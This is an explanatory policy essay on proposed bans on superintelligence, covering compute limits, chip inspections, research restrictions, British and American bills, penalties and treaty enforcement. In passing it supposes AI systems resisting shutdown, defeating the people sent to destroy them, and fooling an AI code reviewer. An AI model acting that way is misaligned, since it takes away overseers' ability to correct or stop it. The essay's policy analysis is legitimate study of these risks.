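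Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI systems' ability directly, but they use computing power as a stand-in. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. Proving intent could be difficult under the British bill. The presumption is harsh on a company that trains a weather model above the limits without permission, but the company could have applied for an exception.

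### How long a forbidden training run would take

A limit on operations is useful only if officials know which groups of chips could exceed it. The calculation is simple:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Chips spend some time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 as its standard chip, which performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) seconds, or about five years, to reach the limit. With 10,000 chips, it would take about three days.

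The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters (groups of connected chips). The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect officials to have registered clusters of each size, counting from the day the agreement takes effect.

| H100 chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> | Time to 10<sup>23</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 |
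| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |

The drafters estimate two years for 16 chips, instead of five. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic that doubles the chip's speed. A cheat would presumably use the faster method, so the drafters' assumption is safer for an inspector.

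The draft requires owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Someone with a cluster just below the threshold would have to run it for years to exceed the main limit, and might well be caught or give up first. A data centre with 10,000 chips would need constant monitoring, by people or instruments, because it could complete a forbidden run in a few days, between inspections held every few months.

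The 10<sup>23</sup> limit on further training is easier to break. Many strong models are free to download and start from, and an undeclared cluster of 16 chips could reach the limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. The draft is also unclear on whether several short runs on one model count as a single long one, and a final text would need to add them together. In the 2025 talk, Scher described an earlier version that set the threshold at eight chips. Returning to eight would double the time a cheat needed, but officials would have many more small clusters to find.

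### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the technical body a list of their contents. The country would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Officials would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into shared facilities, and the owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

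The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts and need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. Officials would have to find such small clusters through sales records, informants, undercover operations and offers to buy the chips.

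Smuggling makes this harder. The drafters estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to exceed the limit in three days. Officials would therefore need to know how many chips they had missed, since finding 95 per cent of the world's supply would give little assurance if the rest were in one secret building.

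Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. But the executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The drafters expect both countries' intelligence services to keep watching each other anyway. A veto would still prevent the inspection, though it would make the other side more suspicious.

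Once inspectors have found the chips, they must determine whether the owner is running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In a typical large training run, these groups work on different data and constantly exchange updates to the model. Groups that are only answering users' questions exchange little data. If the connections are slow enough, the chips can still serve users but cannot train a large model efficiently.

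Training a model is becoming harder to distinguish from running it for customers. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and during the attempts the chips run the model much as they would for a customer. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence too. The owner could declare every job the chips had done, and inspectors could repeat a sample on other machines to see whether the results matched. Power meters could show whether chips the owner called idle had been busy.

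Chips could eventually report how they are being used. Scher and colleagues think two to five years of development might produce chips secure enough for this, but today's chips would not withstand tampering by a government that owned them. Until then, they want inspectors and tamper-proof cameras on site. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

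The drafters also assumed that existing models could not do much dangerous research themselves. That was reasonable in August 2025 but is less so now that AI agents do some of Anthropic's development work. If an existing model can help design a better one, inspectors must check what it is working on as well as whether anyone is training it. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks might become impossible.

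### Introducing the agreement in stages

Since neither the United States nor China is ready to sign the full agreement, Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to it. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or election systems, and would begin to track chips. Next, they would send each other confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods on each other before bringing the agreement into force. After that, researchers would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

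Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But companies could keep training larger models until the agreement took effect. By the drafters' reasoning, each year of delay would leave more chips to find, give governments time to build secret data centres and make existing models better at research.

### The 2023 treaty and the British bill

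Other proposals also limit or monitor compute but specify less about how to check compliance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires safeguards such as outside audits from 10<sup>21</sup>. This treaty is stricter in one respect, because it would ban possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them. In mid-2025, it would have taken 50 to 100 existing models out of service.

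Miotti's proposal is much weaker on inspection. Governments would report their own "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, with no numerical threshold for "large", and would negotiate later over independent inspectors and an enforcement agency. A government could hide a data centre by leaving it out of its report. The proposal also doesn't restrict research.

Section 12 of ControlAI's draft British bill would let the home secretary designate any business that makes, sells, rents out or controls AI computing power in Britain as a regulated provider, starting with the largest. Each provider would have to record who its customers were, how much compute each one used and, as far as it knew, what for. It would have to hand over these records on request and send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and its biggest users. The bill sets no limit on the compute a customer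 may buy.

Every supplier, designated or not, would also have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law. British banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. The home secretary would publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion.

These duties would probably let officials identify a company renting thousands of chips from one supplier. Officials would be less likely to notice a company that divided its work among several suppliers, unless they compared the suppliers' records. The draft also doesn't require a supplier to ask what its customers are doing, so the entry for purpose could stay blank. A British company that rented chips abroad would not appear in a British supplier's records.

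Section 13 would require the home secretary to make developers filter out training data likely to improve a precursor skill, such as hacking, and to stop them from rewarding those skills in training. Ministers would also have to publish the reasoning behind these rules and review it at least every six months.

Section 25 would let inspectors visit the business premises of anyone with these duties, even without suspecting an offence. They could test an AI system there and forbid its developer to watch or record the test. This precaution is sensible because a developer who knew the questions could train the next model to pass. Officials could use what they learned only to carry out the act or to investigate offences under it.

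Sanders' proposed halt to data-centre construction is much cruder, though the same bill would also ban some exports of AI chips, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The halt would be easy to check, since nobody can build a large data centre unnoticed, but companies could still train any model in their existing data centres.

### Limits on research

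If a treaty limited only computing power, developers would keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover work on training methods that use scattered chips, on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this research scientists could do under supervision and which would be banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

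Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. That condition is hard to apply in advance. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. A panel that judged research by its purpose would probably have approved it. Yet the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about seven, according to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

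A ban on publishing might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher also mentions a dispute in the 1990s over encryption software, in which an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech but later withdrew its opinion. Neither case settles whether courts would uphold a ban on AI research, which would affect far more people than nuclear secrecy does.

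### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

Forbidden research is harder to find than forbidden training because it needs so little equipment. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers worked out about half of the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. A laboratory could do the same work without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

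Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using. This would help inspectors, as would the small number of people able to advance the most capable models. There are probably thousands or tens of thousands of them, and most would presumably obey the law.

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden research. Eight target secret projects, and 12 target companies and researchers known to have the necessary skills. Five would check work on monitored chips, and three would slow the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. The table covers the main ones.

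| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness | Cost to privacy or scientific freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects, including those run by governments | Someone inside has to be willing to talk | Low |
| Intelligence gathering and interviews | Secret hiring, chip rentals and research teams | A small team leaves few traces | High for researchers, most of whom will have done nothing wrong |
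| Search warrants and short-notice inspections | Notes, code and records of experiments | Inspectors must know where to look | High for those searched, though a judge could limit it |
| Automated review of code | New training methods at known companies | The company may withhold code or fool the reviewing AI | Moderate, if people see only what the AI flags |
| Resident auditors and software on work computers | Forbidden work in the office | Staff can work elsewhere | High for employees |
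| Official review of research plans and papers | Forbidden work that scientists disclose | Useless against deliberate concealment | High, since officials could stop harmless research |
| Review of training on monitored chips | Secretly developed methods used on a large scale | Misses secret data centres | Low for the public, but inspectors see trade secrets |
| Automated checks on what people ask AI models to do | AI systems doing forbidden research | Must cover nearly every chip, and users can disguise requests | Very high, since it covers everyone's conversations |

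Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower programme could follow the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government project would need more than money, so Scher also suggests asylum for the informant's family. Rewards and protection would work better for exposing large projects than those run by a few people.

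Reviewing training runs could also help enforce limits on research. A secret laboratory might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to build a powerful model with that method. If officials monitored all the large clusters and looked for methods that nobody had published or approved, the laboratory could not use its discovery on a large scale without revealing it.

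Other proposals are weaker. Lie detectors have never been shown to screen people reliably, and Scher suggests using them only to decide whom to investigate further. Having several employees sign statements that their company is obeying the rules would cost almost nothing, but determined conspirators would sign them too. Testing new models for unexplained improvement could reveal that someone had made forbidden progress, but not who had made it or how.

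The most intrusive checks may become the most necessary if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need computers but hardly any scientists. Inspectors would learn less from interviews and have more reason to monitor what AI systems were doing. Automated filters could pass only suspicious cases to a human. But a government that built such a system to look for AI research could easily use it to look for political dissent too. Scher lists political repression among the main risks.

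### Why fixed limits weaken

According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10<sup>22</sup>, and anyone could train it without permission.

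The cluster size that officials would have to watch for would shrink at the same rate. A model that 16 chips could train in five years would need only five or six chips after one year of progress, two after two years, and less than one after three. At that point a powerful home computer might be enough. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computer and think it would be wrong to try.

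Developers can also make AI more capable by using computing that a training limit does not count. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, or give an existing model more time to work on each problem. Better methods for spreading training across distant sites would reduce the need to gather chips in one place. A completely new approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would no longer help.

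Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the research restrictions to slow improvements in what AI models can do with a given amount of computing power. The technical body would also test models trained under supervision to see whether these improvements were continuing. If they were, its head could immediately lower the computing limits for 30 days. Keeping the lower limits for longer would require the executive council's approval.

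In the 2026 paper, Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10 per cent the computing needed for a given ability would fall by about a tenth each year instead of by two thirds, and a hundredfold reduction would take about 42 years instead of four. Real progress wouldn't follow effort so closely, because a single discovery like the transformer could undo years of delay, and AI systems could replace the researchers who had stopped. Still, the potential for such a long delay explains why the drafters insist on restricting research even though they dislike doing it.

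Miotti's treaty includes only the other remedy, a yearly meeting to review the limits. If research continued at the historical rate, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations in just over six years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Governments would have to agree to each reduction, which would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before.

### Inspecting clinics and laboratories

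Human enhancement has no equivalent of the AI chip. Laboratories all over the world use cheap gene-editing materials for ordinary research, so counting them would reveal almost nothing. But anyone who wants an enhanced child must have an embryo placed in a womb, which requires a doctor and usually a clinic. Implants require a surgeon and an operating theatre. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority already licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research laboratories. Its inspectors can examine patients' records and stored embryos without monitoring the general public.

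Limits in this field can also last longer. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, Baroness Harding held up the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on IVF in the 1980s, as an example for superintelligent AI. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Scientists could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long until 2016. The limit never needed recalculating, because embryos do not develop faster each year. Pressure to relax it grew once researchers could reach it, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going further. The AI limits in the MIRI draft would face similar pressure from the first day, because companies have already passed them.

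Inspections still depend on clinics keeping honest records. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and the authorities had not found out in time to stop him. Officials could look for edits after a birth by comparing a child's DNA with the parents'. A child normally has about 70 new mutations scattered at random, so hundreds of changes in places linked to intelligence would stand out. But the state would have to read the DNA of every newborn to find such changes routinely, which is far more intrusive than counting chips in a data centre.

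Even that would not reveal embryo selection. A child chosen from ten embryos, or from a thousand, has an ordinary combination of the parents' genes. A company abroad can score the embryos, as one already does for some British patients. An inspector might find out that a couple had created many embryos, but not why they chose the one they did.

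## Offences, penalties and action against countries that refuse

An inspector who finds a secret AI project can't do much about it unless the law makes the project a crime. An enforceable ban must specify the forbidden act, the state of mind that makes someone guilty, the body with the power to act, and the penalty.

The state of mind that an offence should require is especially hard to settle for AI, because researchers often do not know what a training run will produce. A driver can be guilty of speeding without noticing the speed, while murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure. A ban that punished only people who meant to create a superintelligence would miss most of the dangerous work, but one that ignored intention altogether could imprison people for an accident.

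### Offences in the British bill

ControlAI's draft of May 2026 creates several offences, which differ in what the prosecutor must prove about the offender's mind.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or recklessness | Life in prison; for organisations, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
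| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | The same |
| Pursuing a precursor accelerant, such as automated AI research | Intention | The same |
| Failing to take precautions that the home secretary requires | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine, with the amount left to regulations |
| Giving false information or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
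| Disobeying an inspector or an official order | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Prosecutors would probably charge recklessness most often. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant that turns out to be much better at hacking than the previous version. Because hacking is a precursor skill, the presumption of substantial risk in section 8 applies, so the prosecutor only has to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. If the company had skipped a required precaution connected with the risk, such as filtering hacking manuals out of the training data, that alone would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

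The court would also consider whether the company had ignored warnings or taken extra precautions. But it could not give credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence after its creation, so a company could not cite its alignment research in its defence.

The draft does not make clear whether a developer could rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The rule about skipped precautions allows for "evidence to the contrary", but the presumption itself does not mention it, and a court might take the omission as deliberate. If so, a student who doubled a tiny model's score on a simple hacking test could not argue that the risk was negligible, only that going ahead was reasonable.

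The deployment offence has the opposite weakness, because it requires intention. British courts usually presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the act criminal, so a company would probably be guilty only if it knew that its system was a superintelligence. A business that bought a foreign model and released it without checking what it could do might therefore commit no offence.

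### How far "facilitating" reaches

Section 7 treats deliberately improving a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, so it could apply to people whose job is to make AI safer. Testers often give a model better tools and instructions to find out the worst it could do, and in hacking tests that means deliberately making it better at hacking. The draft has no exemption for testers, and it rules out the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The prohibition also binds the state, so it could also apply to the government's own AI Security Institute.

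The examples of facilitation in section 7 are also not a complete list, so a prosecutor could argue that designing chips or publishing a new training method facilitates superintelligence, but would still have to prove intention or recklessness. People should be able to tell in advance whether their work could send them to prison for life, and under this wording many AI researchers could not.

The maximum sentence is the same for improving a hacking program as for releasing a superintelligence. Under section 17, judges must consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation with the authorities. The list leaves out how close the work came to producing a superintelligence, which seems the most important factor. A judge could still consider this under ordinary sentencing principles, but Parliament could easily add it to the list or set a lower maximum for precursor work.

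### Fines, forfeiture and defences

An organisation's maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage limit applies above a turnover of £180 million. A company with a turnover of £10 billion would face a fine of up to £1 billion, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover, or about £1.4 million, for each day the offence continued. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would face a fine of at most £18 million and no daily fine.

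Such a company would have more to fear from forfeiture. After a conviction, the court must order the company to hand over any models, data, code, hardware and research records relevant to the offence, including backups. It must then order their destruction, except for items that investigators need. This would remove most of the financial motive, since a company could not pay the fine and keep the machine. Copies could still survive if the court did not know about them or could not reach them.

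The rule could also punish innocent businesses. Many developers rent their chips, and the draft makes no exception for hardware that belongs to someone else. A data-centre owner who suspected nothing, or even reported the customer, could lose thousands of chips.

Individual employees would also be liable. Anyone who was partly responsible for an organisation's offence, or took part in work that contributed to it, would be treated as having committed it. To escape conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had suspicions and kept working would probably fail to meet at least the second condition.

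ControlAI's clause reverses the normal rule that the prosecution must prove guilt. In 2001 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the view that under a similar clause in the drugs laws, defendants should only have to produce some evidence for their defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. A court might read ControlAI's clause the same way.

The engineer could also report the project. The home secretary would have to set up a scheme that gave whistleblowers immunity if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach. Another scheme would protect developers who reported their own accidents after taking the required precautions. Both schemes are sensible, because people who expect a life sentence have a strong reason to hide a dangerous result. But the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, and the home secretary would have six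 months to create the schemes. For up to three months, people who reported an accident would have no guaranteed protection from prosecution.

The May draft also contains simple errors that Parliament could quickly correct. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking section 13(7), but that subsection requires the home secretary to review an official assessment. The offence of failing to take precautions is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty.

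### The American bill and its new department

The American bill relies more on a permanent regulator. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by a cabinet member and advised by a board of experts. The British draft leaves enforcement to the home secretary, who could delegate it to an existing public body.

The department would monitor advanced systems from development onward and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. According to Tom's Guide, it could also order a developer to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. This would probably be the hardest part of the plan to carry out, since such a system might defeat the people sent to destroy it, so most of the department's useful work would have to come before one was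 built.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting outside any company, if they break the law recklessly. An engineer following a manager's orders would therefore seem safer than under the British draft.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the bill's penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is accurate for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear programme, which carries up to 20 years. But the closest nuclear equivalent is making an atomic weapon without authority, which has carried a minimum of 25 years under American law since 2004, so the bill is more lenient.

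Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. They could also lose intellectual property and other assets connected to the violation. Investors might risk a large fine if the possible profits were larger, but they could lose the whole company if it were dissolved. Dissolution would also hurt employees and customers who had no part in the offence, and former staff could take their knowledge to another firm. The sponsors' summary does not explain how federal officials would cancel a charter, which American companies normally get from a state such as Delaware.

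According to the same summary, by Sanders and Casar, these penalties apply to breaches of both the temporary pause and the permanent ban. A manager who approved further training of an existing model during the pause could in principle get the same sentence as one who tried to build a superintelligence.

The pause could last a long time because the government would first have to set up the AI department, recruit experts and issue rules, which companies would probably challenge in court. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its component agencies joined in March 2003, but they already had staff and rules. A government could also prolong the pause by delaying the rules or end it quickly by issuing weak ones, depending on its view of AI.

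### Duties towards countries outside the agreement

A national ban does not cover most of the world's developers. The British offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, although a superintelligence built in California could endanger Britain just as much. Both bills would therefore require the government to seek an international ban. ControlAI wants any agreement to let member countries take measures to induce others to join.

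Article I of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each member to stay out of superintelligence development and stop everyone in its territory from pursuing it. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it in countries that had not joined. They could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to those countries.

This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise not to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons. That treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war, so they think even one such failure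 would be too many.

Article XI sets out how members would settle disputes. A country that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the executive council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

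The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so it could not rule against either without that country's agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15 countries that would decide most matters by majority vote. That council could find the United States or China in breach, but neither is likely to give other countries that power.

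The earlier version also makes leaving very difficult. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. This would prevent a repeat of what happened when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept its nuclear facilities and used them to build weapons. Leaving would also gain a country very little, because it would still be subject to military action if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

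### Force as a last resort

Article XII of both drafts authorises "Protective Actions". If there were credible evidence that a country or group was trying to build a superintelligence, or was about to, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its facilities. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

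The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The executive council would review each action, but only after it had begun.

A fairly small amount of computing could trigger action. A university in a non-member country could exceed the 10<sup>22</sup>-operation limit by running 100 H100 chips for three days. The draft would presume that the university was trying to build superintelligence, which would make it a possible target. Proportionality should rule out an airstrike in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

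Attacking another country's data centre could easily start a war. A non-member would not have agreed to tolerate the attack, and its allies might join in. The legal justification is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but it refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether it covers an attack that is about to happen, and a training run is even further from an armed attack. Members could not solve this by agreeing among themselves, because the Charter overrides other treaties.

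The precedents that Scher and colleagues give are not reassuring either. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran responded to those strikes by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. They also cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a secret AI project could be just as wrong, because a building full of computers looks much the same whatever the computers are doing.

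Scher and colleagues accept that force is dangerous and want members to use it only after diplomacy has failed. They argue that governments that understood the threat would act in self-defence with or without a treaty, so it is better to state in advance what would provoke an attack and what would limit it. They also think sanctions alone would not deter a leader who wrongly saw superintelligence as a prize. To be deterred, such a leader would have to believe that other countries would destroy the project before it succeeded.

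These are good reasons to write down the limits, but they do not show that an attack would be worth the risk. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Suppose a superintelligence would carry that risk and a foreign project had an even chance of building one. Stopping the project for good would then remove a 5 per cent chance of extinction. That might justify a limited strike on a country without nuclear weapons. But if the country had them, and the strike had a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the attacker would be exchanging a risk of extinction for an equal risk of nuclear war, which would probably leave more survivors. The strike might also only delay the project. Force is therefore much more plausible as a deterrent against weaker countries than against the two that lead in AI.

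### Whether enforcement would give governments too much power

Some of the powers in these proposals would worry people who have no interest in building AI. Under the British draft, the home secretary could order a developer to stop work by issuing a suspension notice, without going to court first. The draft sets no maximum length for the notice. It sets tighter limits on emergency directions, which the home secretary could give even to a developer who had broken no rule. These would last up to six months, and the home secretary would have to explain any renewal to Parliament. The same limits would be sensible for suspension notices.

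A wider worry is that a ban would give governments too much power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments can already ban dangerous technology, and that bans on chemical weapons and limits on nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that one more ban would matter a great deal to the AI industry but add little to state power, and that most people would hardly notice it because building the most advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips. They concede that a laptop might be enough in ten years if research continues, and see this as a reason to stop the research now.

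Their reply works well for limits on chips but less well for limits on research, because governments can count chips in a data centre without learning anything about private individuals, but they have to watch researchers to enforce limits on research. The treaty in the book's supplement would let officials monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues removed "whereabouts" from their later version but kept employment monitoring.

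They also want each country to set penalties severe enough to deter forbidden research, and suggest in a footnote that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. Rewards could make some of these penalties unnecessary. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills, and governments could similarly pay AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban.

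Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their ban would also stop governments from building superintelligence. This matters because a state that banned private development while continuing its own would gain enormous power. The British draft also binds the state, but a court that confiscates a forbidden model may let the government keep it for investigation, with no time limit. Parliament could require a judge to review this arrangement regularly and officials to keep the model switched off.

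Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence if there is no agreement. If they are right, even intrusive enforcement could leave people freer overall. But they are comparing a power that governments would gain immediately with one that somebody might gain later, so people who doubt that superintelligence is near have good reason to demand strict limits on enforcement.

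### A person created in breach of a ban

Courts could punish scientists who illegally created an enhanced person much as they would punish AI developers. In Britain, anyone who places a genetically altered embryo in a woman, outside the permitted exceptions, can go to prison for up to ten years. France treats reproductive cloning as a "crime against the human species", punishable by up to 30 years in prison. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for his part in creating the first gene-edited babies.

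The British AI draft requires courts to destroy what the offender made, but a ban on enhancing embryos could apply that rule only before pregnancy. Officials could seize a clinic's equipment and its altered embryos before anyone used them, but they could not force a pregnant woman to have an abortion. After birth, the child would have the same rights as any other. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every member state except the United States has ratified, forbids discrimination based on a child's "birth or other status". That wording is broad enough to protect a child whose conception was illegal.

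Punishing the parents would be difficult too, because imprisoning them would harm the child. A legislator could reasonably apply the criminal penalties only to doctors, scientists and companies. This would weaken the deterrent for parents who arranged the procedure abroad, but they would still need professionals to carry it out.

Lesser restrictions would also cause problems. A government might want to keep an enhanced adult out of powerful jobs, but American law has generally forbidden employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information since 2008. Forbidding the person to have children would meet even stronger objections, because the person would have committed no crime. In 1942 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required the sterilisation of some repeat criminals, because it treated similar offenders unequally. The court also described having children as one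 of the basic civil rights.

A healthy adult who chose an illegal brain implant would be in a weaker position than a child, because the adult had taken part in the offence. A court could impose a fine or a prison sentence, and a regulator could make the manufacturer switch off the device's software. Removing the implant by force would be much harder to justify. In 1985 the US Supreme Court refused to let Virginia operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet as evidence, and brain surgery is far more dangerous. Removal might also change who the person was. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, said that the implant that warned her of seizures had become part of her. She had to give it up when its maker ran out of money.

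The hardest case would be a running copy of a human brain that counted as a superintelligence under the British draft. After a conviction, the court would have to order its destruction, even if it had memories and feelings and wanted to live. A judge who considered the copy a person could delay the destruction only while investigators needed it. The draft was presumably not written with such a case in mind, but Parliament could let courts order secure confinement instead.

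## Whether such bans can be passed and kept

Penalties matter only if legislators pass a ban and governments keep enforcing it. No country has outlawed superintelligence yet, so the best evidence comes from earlier attempts to ban cloning, gene-edited babies and certain weapons.

### The United Nations talks on cloning

In August 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning (cloning to make a baby). Agreement should have been easy, since no government defended the practice. Isasi and Annas, two of the lawyers behind the 2002 draft convention, hoped in *Arbitrage, Bioethics, and Cloning* (2003) that the treaty would set a precedent for worldwide rules on other genetic technologies.

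The UN talks on a cloning treaty stalled over research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), France and Germany had left research cloning out of their proposal because they knew that states would not agree on it. The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries objected to destroying the embryos and insisted on a treaty against both research and reproductive cloning. Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning would not sign such a treaty.

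On 6 November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to put the matter off for two years. Fifteen countries abstained and 17 were absent. If one country had switched sides, the talks would have continued.

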